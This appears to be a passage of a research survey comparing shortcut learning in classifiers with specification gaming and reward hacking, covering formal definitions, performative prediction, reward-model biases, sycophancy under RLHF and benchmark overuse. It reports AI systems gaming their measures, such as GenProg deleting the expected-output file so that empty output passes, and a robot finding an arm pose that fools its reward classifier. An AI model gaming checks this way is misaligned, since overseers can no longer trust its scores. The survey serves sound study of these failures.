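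In the best-known case, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game that rewards only reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

Langosco and colleagues compare goal misgeneralization in agents to supervised models' reliance on unreliable features, since in both cases the model works on the training distribution and fails outside it. They note that failures of capability and failures of goal are hard to tell apart in supervised learning. For an agent, capability roughly means understanding how the environment works, and a classifier has no environment to understand. Retraining a classifier's last layer offers a rough way to separate the two kinds of failure. The Waterbirds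 networks that recovered after this retraining could already detect bird features but had given them too little weight, which resembles an agent with the right skills and the wrong goal.

Whether the two failures differ depends on what counts as part of the specification. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues used the term broadly, to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. By that standard, a set of CoinRun levels with every coin in the same place is a faulty specification, and so is a set of photographs in which every cow is on grass, so goal misgeneralisation and shortcut learning would often count as specification gaming. The 2022 article, which shares two authors with the earlier one, depends on a narrower meaning, in which a specification can be correct even if the training environment leaves out important situations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*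 (2025) points out that the two problems can also occur together, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises badly from it.

### The case for a single failure

A simple argument supports Geirhos and colleagues. A shortcut classifier and a gaming agent both score well without doing what their designers intended, and neither needs to influence the measure used to score it. If this is true, the two failures differ only in what kind of system is learning.

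It is only loosely true that both kinds of system fail to do what their designers intended. The Lego agent never stacked the bricks, but the horse classifier was right about the tagged photographs, which did show horses. It did so in a way its designers had not intended, and this led to wrong answers only on other pictures, such as the sports car with the tag pasted in.

Whether that counts as failure depends on what the designers wanted. Geirhos and colleagues argue that researchers usually want a model to have an ability, such as recognising objects, and that a dataset is useful only as long as it is a good proxy for that ability. Researchers rarely care about reproducing the dataset's labels, which a lookup table could do. On this view, the horse classifier had failed before anyone showed it a sports car. Krakovna and colleagues explain specification gaming with a similar example, in which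 a student gets the right answers by copying another student's homework and doesn't learn the material. But if the designers only wanted correct labels for photographs like those in the dataset, the horse classifier mostly succeeded.

### How far the measure is at fault

In the cow photographs, the intended rule (shape) and the unintended rule (background) had the same loss when both cues fitted the labels perfectly. The unintended rule had the lower loss when the background fitted better or the labels recorded dairy farms. But when shape fitted better, the intended rule had the lower loss, and a classifier that still relied on the background did worse than it could have, even on the proxy.

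Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to a misspecified task, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They warn that a better algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one would miss. If a classifier relies on the background even though shape would fit the data better, its failure does not match this description, because a better algorithm could correct the failure with the same data and loss.

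Agents can fail in this way too. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese placed at random within a region in the upper right corner of each maze. When the region was larger than one square, going to the corner did not always lead to the cheese. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, although it would have earned more by looking for the cheese.

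Even the Lego example may belong here. If stacking and flipping earned the same reward, as Krakovna and colleagues' account suggests, the case is like the dataset in which both cues fit perfectly. But Popov and colleagues report a reward four times as large for a finished stack as for a raised brick. If the version with the flipped brick used the same values, stacking would have scored more, and the agent learned a lower-scoring behaviour that was easier to find.

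Other examples on Krakovna's list are also poor ways to maximise a score. An agent playing the Atari game Elevator Action stayed on the first floor and repeatedly killed the first enemy for a small reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues note in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) that known examples of reward hacking do not always achieve the highest possible proxy reward. Faults in the learner contribute to some cases of both shortcut learning and specification gaming, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two.

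### Gaming without influence

The remaining claim, that neither failure requires influence over the measure, is true if "the measure" means the evaluator. But the Lego agent changed the situation its reward function scored, and the horse classifier could not do that. These two cases therefore cannot show that influence makes no difference.

Language models provide a closer comparison. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model trained on people's judgements scores a language model's responses, and further training of the language model raises that score. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that this is essentially a one-step problem, because the language model's response to one prompt does not affect which prompt comes next.

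Reward hacking can occur even when the prompts and the reward model stay the same. Laidlaw and colleagues used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one to represent the true reward. When they trained a language model on the proxy with no penalty for moving away from its original behaviour, its score on the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16.

An agent can therefore game its reward without an influence channel, so the argument that shortcut learning and specification gaming are the same failure is stronger than the Lego example suggests. But a language model also differs from a classifier in the range of its outputs. A classifier chooses from a short list of labels, and each training picture is labelled with the right one. A language model can write almost any text, including text unlike the examples people judged to train the reward model.

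### Failing during training or afterwards

The strongest reason for separating the two failures is that they appear at different times. A gaming agent already fails at the task during training, while a shortcut classifier usually answers correctly on its training distribution and fails elsewhere.

When a classifier's labels are correct, each label is the answer the designers want. A low expected loss on the training distribution $P$ therefore means that the classifier gives the answers they want on $P$, and it can fail badly only on inputs that are rare or absent there. A faulty reward function, however, can assign a high reward to a state the designers would reject, such as an upturned brick, so an agent can score highly while failing.

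The timing affects how people discover the problem. Anyone watching the Lego agent in training could see that it was not stacking bricks. The CoinRun agent reliably reached the coin in its training levels, so watching it there would not reveal the problem. Reading the horse classifier's answers to tagged photographs would not reveal its problem either.

The difference between the two failures also affects how to fix them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more often in the test levels. They didn't need to change the reward function, because it was already correct in the new levels. More practice with Lego bricks in new positions would not have helped in the same way as long as an upturned brick still earned the reward.

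Agents and classifiers can't be distinguished by whether they fail on their training distribution or only outside it. The CoinRun agent failed only outside its training distribution. The health-care program, a supervised model, failed on its training distribution because its labels recorded cost, while its designers wanted to identify illness.

The Pinball agent is harder to classify. If the aim was a high score in the video game, the agent succeeded in training, and its method would fail only on a real machine, which would probably tilt. That makes the method a shortcut, like those of the robots that adapt to a simulation. If the aim was to play pinball as people do, with the flippers, the agent failed even in training. Krakovna's list counts it as specification gaming, but we can't tell from the agent's behaviour which aim to use.

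The mushroom networks are on the same list, and their examples also broke the i.i.d. assumption, since each mushroom's label could be predicted from the one before. But examples can depend on one another without depending on the model's outputs. Here, only the order of presentation linked them. A network that kept track of its place in the sequence could answer correctly without using the images, but it had no influence over the sequence. If someone shuffled the same mushrooms, its alternating answers would be right about half the time. A classifier that treats every picture separately could not use the cue at all.

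Judged by when it fails, this is a shortcut, because the answers were right in the original order and would be wrong in a different one. The table compares these cases, and its last column covers only training.

| System | Did what the designers wanted in training? | Influence on its inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Horse classifier | Mostly, if they wanted correct labels | No |
| Mushroom networks | Yes, if they wanted correct labels | No |
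| Health-care program | No | No |
| CoinRun agent | Yes | Yes |
| Pinball agent | Yes, if they wanted a high score | Yes |
| Lego agent | No | Yes |

Failures occur both early and late, whether or not the learner can influence the situations it meets in training. The timing depends on whether the feedback is correct in those situations. Influence affects the timing indirectly, because it can change which situations arise.

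### Situations that nobody sampled

An agent in training tries out actions partly at random, which can take it into states its designers didn't have in mind. In one simulated football exercise on Krakovna's list, a player is supposed to score against a goalkeeper one-on-one. The agent learned to kick the ball out of bounds instead. The goalkeeper then had to throw the ball back in, which left the player with a clear shot.

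The horse classifier could use only cues that people had left in the photographs, so in principle someone could have found them all by inspecting the dataset. But nobody can inspect an agent's training data in advance, because the data depend on what the agent does.

Another entry shows how exploration can turn a classifier's mistake into specification gaming. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker. Its designers trained a classifier to tell pictures of the finished task from other pictures, and used the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot found an unusual arm position that the classifier scored at 1.0, even though the object was not on the marker. The classifier's training data had included no negative examples of this kind. The mistake might never have mattered on a fixed set of ordinary pictures, but the robot's search led it to pictures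 that triggered the mistake.

Some systems explore possible rules more widely than their designers expect, without changing any inputs. Krakovna's list includes a genetic algorithm for classifying images that worked out the labels from where the files were stored on a hard drive. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs, went further by changing what it was scored against. Its score came from comparing a repaired program's output with the correct output stored in a file. GenProg deleted the file and had the program output nothing, which satisfied the comparison. Deleting the file required influence over the evaluator, which the image classifier did not need.

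Exploration makes an agent's failures harder to foresee, but it does not distinguish shortcut learning from specification gaming. The CoinRun agent explored its levels freely, yet it failed because of where the designers had placed the coin. The language models in RLHF did not reach new prompts, but they still found responses that the reward model overrated.

### A definition of hackable rewards

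Formal definitions might settle the question, since they do not rely on a sense of what an agent or a loophole is. Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the expected total rewards of a policy $\pi$ under each. The pair is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

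$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

so that a change from one policy to the other raises one reward and lowers the other.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms but is worth less to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable, because it never scores one choice of rooms above another that the owner values more.

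The definition applies to a classifier if one treats classification as a decision with a single step. The state is a picture $x$ and the action is a label. Suppose that every picture has one right answer, and let $c(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives it. With $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the conditions the designers care about, as before, the two rewards are

$$J_P = \sum_x P(x)\,c(x), \qquad J_Q = \sum_x Q(x)\,c(x)$$

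These are the classifier's accuracies on $P$ and on $Q$. Both count the same answers as correct and differ only in how much weight they give each picture.

If $P$ and $Q$ are identical, the pair is unhackable. If they differ, some picture $a$ is more common in $P$ and some picture $b$ is more common in $Q$. If a classifier then gets slightly better on $a$ and slightly worse on $b$, its accuracy rises on $P$ and falls on $Q$, provided that the loss on $b$ divided by the gain on $a$ lies between $Q(a)/Q(b)$ and $P(a)/P(b)$. The first ratio is always smaller than the second, so such a value always exists. Any difference between training and use therefore makes the pair hackable, even if one has only a few more brown horses than the other.

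This is a special case of a theorem by Skalse and colleagues. If every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of unhackability is arguably too strict, and that hackability is far from a guarantee that hacking will occur. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a poor proxy score and a high true reward can make a pair hackable, even if training on the proxy would be very unlikely to find that policy.

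The result changes when the set of policies is smaller. For any finite set with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that every reward function is unhackable with respect to some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and doesn't treat them all as equal. One can shrink the set to the two rules that matter in a shortcut, the intended one and the unintended one. If background fits the cow photographs better than shape does, scoring 95% on $P$ and 50% on $Q$ while shape scores 90% on both, then $P$ and $Q$ are hackable. In the stars-and-moons experiment, location and shape both score 100% in training. Switching between them doesn't increase the proxy reward, so $P$ and $Q$ are unhackable on these two rules, even though the experiment is a standard example of a shortcut.

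Under the same restriction, a standard example of specification gaming can fail to count as reward hacking. The Lego agent flipped a brick instead of stacking it. If stacking earned it more proxy reward than flipping did, the proxy and the true reward would rank those two behaviours in the same order, and the two reward functions would be unhackable on them.

### A definition that needs a baseline

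Laidlaw and colleagues think the requirement for an unhackable proxy is too strict to be realistic. They want a definition that excludes proxies that were never reasonable, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and specifies how bad the result must be to count as hacking. Both parts of their definition use a *base policy*, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimisation.

The proxy $\tilde R$ must correlate with the true reward $R$, with a correlation $r > 0$, over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy $\pi$ optimised for the proxy satisfies

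$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

so that it does worse on the true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate the flow among human drivers. Average speed is a good proxy for short journeys when the self-driving cars behave much like human drivers. Optimising it taught the cars to block the on-ramps, which let the motorway traffic move freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

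A classifier has no obvious base policy. One candidate is a classifier that guesses. If the background fits 95% of the cow photographs in training and half of those in use, the two rewards have a correlation of about 0.62 for a guesser on the photographs in use, so the proxy is reasonable in this sense. But a classifier that follows the background is right half the time in use, as often as the guesser, so it does not count as hacking its reward. If the base policy is instead an older classifier that recognises 90% of the animals by shape, the correlation is still positive and the same background classifier counts as hacking.

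The table gives the verdicts for the four versions of the cow dataset, assuming that training produced the unintended rule. The first two verdict columns show whether the pair of rewards is hackable, and the last two show whether the trained classifier has hacked its reward.

| Dataset | Skalse and colleagues, all classifiers | Skalse and colleagues, two rules only | Laidlaw and colleagues, base policy guesses | Laidlaw and colleagues, base policy is 90% accurate |
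|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cues fit perfectly | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Background fits better | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shape fits better | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Labels record dairy farms | Yes | Yes | Depends on the labels | Depends on the labels |

In the last row, the two rules are recognising cows and recognising dairy farms. How well the second rule identifies cows depends on how many farm photographs contain a cow.

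If the base policy is guessing, most of the earlier experiments would not count as reward hacking either. The pneumonia network still ranked patients in Indiana far better than chance, and BERT scored slightly above 50% once its cue words were useless. The linear classifier that Puli and colleagues trained would count, because it was right less than 40% of the time on data where the shortcut usually pointed to the wrong label. A shortcut usually has to become misleading, not just uninformative, before the classifier does worse than guessing.

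Neither definition depends on whether the system is an agent or can influence its inputs. Both can apply to a decision with one step, and both can count some shortcuts as reward hacking and exclude others. The result depends on which alternatives one compares and, for Laidlaw and colleagues, on the base policy. They cite the study of the health-care program among examples of real-world harm from reward hacking. By their own definition, the program is an example only if it chose patients less well than a suitable base policy, such as the way health systems had chosen them before.

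## When does a classifier gain influence over its own loss?

A classifier trained on a bank's old loan records has a fixed loss, because its predictions cannot change who repaid those loans. The loss is no longer fixed once the bank uses the predictions to set interest rates and trains the next version on the resulting loans.

### Predictions that change outcomes

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In its example, a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, which changes the labels. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) adds that applicants who know about the model may change their payment habits to get a better score,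 which changes the inputs. The bank might correct for the interest rate by predicting the risk of default at each rate, but applicants' reactions to the model are harder to correct for.

A correlation that was reliable in old records can fail because people act on it. Krueger and colleagues mention a 2015 model that predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction matched the records because doctors had treated these patients more aggressively. If a hospital gave them less care because of the prediction, asthma would no longer indicate a low risk.

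To describe such cases, Perdomo and colleagues write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of examples that results from using a model with weights $\theta$. The model's expected loss on that distribution is its *performative risk*:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\big[\ell(h(x;\theta),\, y)\big]$$

The weights now also affect the distribution, as an agent's policy does in reinforcement learning. If $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$, the formula describes a fixed loss again.

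### Stable and optimal models

Organisations usually respond to changing data by retraining. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data its own use produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss when each is measured on the data its own use produces.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. The input $x$ is +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$, and the true probability is

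$$P(\text{heads} \mid x) = \tfrac12 + (\mu + \varepsilon\theta)\,x$$

where $\mu$ is the pattern that exists without any prediction and $\varepsilon$ is how strongly predictions push the outcome. With squared error as the loss, the stable model has $\theta = \mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one has $\theta = \mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table gives the results for $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$.

| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads when $x = 1$ | Actual chance once the model is in use | Performative risk |
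|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any model was in use | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

Repeated retraining moves $\theta$ from 0.2 to 0.24, then to 0.248, and it settles at 0.25. This stable model's predictions are exactly right. The optimal model is overconfident but has a lower loss, because its more extreme predictions make the coin less random.

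Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) separate two ways to lower the performative risk. *Learning* means fitting the present data better, and *steering* means moving the data to a distribution that is easier to predict. Replacing the stable coin model with the optimal one would raise the loss on the existing data from 0.188 to 0.194. The replacement helps only because using the new model then changes the coin, which lowers the loss by 0.011.

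Retraining cannot find this improvement, because each round is ordinary supervised learning, which compares models on data already collected. The bank's model may cause defaults, but retraining does not select models for causing them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces never contradict it. They add that these data generally do not show how any other model would perform in use.

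Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not respond too strongly to changes in the model. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge, and the losses of neural networks are usually not convex.

### When training selects for side effects

Krueger and colleagues studied when training favours models that shift their own data. In their terms, there is an *incentive* for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve measured performance. The incentive is *revealed* if the training method would produce the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and experience, and *hidden* otherwise.

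Their diagrams use arrows for paths of influence to show where such incentives can exist. A learner can have an incentive to influence anything downstream of its output. In supervised learning on i.i.d. data, the output has no path to later data. In reinforcement learning, there is a path to the agent's next state, and designers usually want the agent to use it. Two further diagrams show cases where the path exists but designers do not want training to exploit it: a supervised model whose predictions affect later data, and a myopic agent, which is supposed to maximise only its immediate reward.

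The researchers built a very small test for the supervised case. At each step, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the most accurate prediction is zero for both. If the model predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other's variance drops from its usual value, $\sigma^2$, to zero at the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by $\sigma^2$ at the next step. Shifting the data therefore lowers the total loss whenever $\sigma^2$ is greater than 0.25.

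Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to do this. The gradient at each step measures how the current error would change if the prediction changed while the current targets stayed fixed. On average, it pushes both predictions towards zero. The reduction in error comes one step later, so it is not part of the gradient for the prediction that caused it.

The result was often different with *population-based training*, which trains many models side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. A model that happened to predict more than 0.5 at the previous step now has an easier target and a lower loss, so the algorithm is more likely to copy it. Krueger and colleagues found that failures were more common with large populations, which contain more unusual models,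 and with short intervals, which allow more rounds of copying.

The same pattern appeared in a reinforcement learning test. Cooperating lowered an agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raised its next reward by 1, and the researchers set training to count only the immediate reward. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned not to cooperate, but population-based training with large populations and short intervals often produced cooperation. When the researchers replaced the copying procedure with one that maximised the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. This supports the explanation that selection over a longer period made the delayed benefit count in training.

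Delayed effects can also influence training by accident. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, led to mostly cooperative behaviour in 10 of 30 runs without any copying between agents. An agent usually repeated its previous action, so the reward from cooperating one step earlier often arrived while it was cooperating again, and Q-learning credited that reward to the current action. The researchers had to choose the starting conditions to get this result.

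As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one learner's action went to another. This brought cooperation close to the level of ordinary training in most cases, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one step. The remedy did not work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. At equal accuracy, it shifted the data more than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60%. Because the researchers built the effect of recommendations on users into the simulation, the result shows what selection adds but does not measure how strongly real recommenders affect people.

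When a classifier's outputs affect its later data, training can teach it to exploit that influence only if the training procedure selects models by results that include the effects of their outputs. A company could introduce this kind of selection by deploying several recommenders and keeping the one that predicts clicks best, without changing how it trains each one.

### Shortcuts in reward models

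Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds this kind of selection on purpose, but the first stage has a fixed loss. People compare two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$, and a reward model learns a score $r$ such that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big)$$

This is the logistic classifier from the account of gradient starvation, where the output is now the difference between the two scores. *DynaCF* (2026) accordingly describes reward models' preference for long, neatly formatted or confident answers as shortcut learning, as Geirhos and colleagues define it.

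Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured such preferences by rewriting answers to increase one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The models disagreed with the majority of judges in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices.

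Annotators' choices in the training data slightly favored some of these cues. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs for jargon, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. But a strong preference is not always a shortcut, since the models preferred answers formatted as lists in 89.5% of the rewritten pairs and people mostly agreed with them.

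### From a length cue to a trained policy

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) examined length as a shortcut in a classifier that supplies the reward for a language model. They trained small logistic classifiers to tell expert answers, written by a stronger language model, from the answers of the model they wanted to improve. The classifiers used only eight features of an answer, including its length, topics, and ratings of how helpful and harmless it was. One classifier covered answers for adults and another answers for children. In a first test, the classifiers had to tell expert answers from those of a separate language model, and they reached AUCs of 0.833 and 0.910 on held-out data.

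In the second stage, the researchers used the classifier's output as the reward for training a language model. They point out that a classifier fitted only to the original model's answers can keep rewarding features that no longer distinguish the current answers from the expert ones. They identify length as a shortcut that the language model could exploit. If the expert answers are usually longer than the original model's, the classifier may reward length, and the language model can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better. The classifier's weights stay the same, but the language model moves towards answers unlike any in the classifier's training data.

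The researchers' main method therefore refits the classifier on the language model's recent answers during training. Refitting gives the classifier an influence channel, because its scores shape the answers it later trains on. This channel can help the classifier unlearn a shortcut such as favouring long answers. If the language model starts to write long but poor answers, refitting supplies the exceptions the classifier needs, which are long answers that are not from the experts. A language model that had first learned to imitate the expert answers won 79.0% of decided comparisons with the original model, and 85.8% after further training with a refitted classifier. These figures do not show how much of the gain came from refitting.

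Optimisation does not strengthen every unwanted behaviour. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied agreement with users' mistaken beliefs. In the standard theory of this training, the trained policy is a reweighted version of the original one:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. Suppose 20% of the original answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake, and the reward model scores every such answer higher than the others by an amount $\delta$. If $\beta\delta = 2$, the share of agreeing answers rises to 65%. If the reward model instead favours corrections by the same amount, the share falls to 3%. If the original policy never agrees with the mistake, optimisation has nothing to amplify.

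Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or disputes a reply. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model produce several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of answers to choose from, the selected answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and less often on the rest.

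### Removing one shortcut at a time

Developers often try to correct a reward model by penalising the feature it overvalues. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty for each word fragment in its answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. Changes to the training data can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that reward models trained on data curated to remove a preference for long answers could prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

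Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem to another feature, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. An i.i.d. test set has a similar limitation. With a reward model, however, optimisation against the model determines the new distribution, so a tester can produce that distribution by running the optimisation. The researchers recommend doing this with at least two starting models and measuring confidence and flattery as well as length. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it worked.

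### Choosing models by their benchmark scores

People can also do the selecting. Researchers train many classifiers, compare them on the same public test set and build on those that score best. The test images and labels stay the same, so no single classifier influences its own score. But a classifier the researchers keep may have scored well partly by luck, because it suited those images, as in regressional Goodhart.

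Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, looked for this effect after almost a decade of heavy use. They repeated the procedures that had produced the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, drawing new photographs from the same sources. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, a collection of much smaller pictures. The researchers divided the change in error into three parts:

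$$L_S - L_{S'} = \underbrace{(L_S - L_{\mathcal{D}})}_{\text{adaptivity}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}} - L_{\mathcal{D}'})}_{\text{distribution}} + \underbrace{(L_{\mathcal{D}'} - L_{S'})}_{\text{sampling}}$$

$S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ are the distributions they come from. The first part measures the effect of test reuse. The last part is random error. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, this error was too small to explain the drop.

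Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the classifiers barely changed. If reuse had caused the drop, later classifiers should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones, because researchers had had more time to adapt them to the old test set. Recht and colleagues concluded instead that the new images were probably slightly harder.

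Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found a reason why the new images might be harder. To match the difficulty of the two ImageNet test sets, Recht and colleagues had asked crowd workers whether each image showed the object in its label, and then chose new images with similar approval rates. With only about ten workers per image, some poor images got high rates by luck. The new pool contained more poor images than the original test set, so matching on these rates let more of them into the new test set. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, average approval was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained, so test reuse could account for only a small part of the drop.

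Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this more directly in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks and chose settings such as the learning rate using either a separate validation set or the test set. Each search compared 30 combinations of settings. Choosing on the test set raised the reported accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by about 1 to 1.6 points on a small paraphrase task. Nearly half of the CIFAR-10 searches showed no gain, almost always because the same settings scored best on both sets. The ranking of network designs stayed the same on three benchmarks, and only one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two.

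Fregonara and colleagues tested random searches one at a time, so their figures do not include the effect of many research groups reusing a test set for years. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers one reason why even that effect may be small. Classifiers trained on the same benchmark tend to make similar predictions, so their test scores differ less by chance, and picking the highest scorer favors lucky classifiers less.

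These studies address adaptation to particular test images, but selection can also favour a shortcut that works on all data from the same source. Recht and colleagues took their new photographs from the same sources as the old ones, so a classifier that relied on a background common to both sets would keep its advantage. Likewise, anyone who compared classifiers by their scores on the horse photographs would have favoured those that used the source tag.
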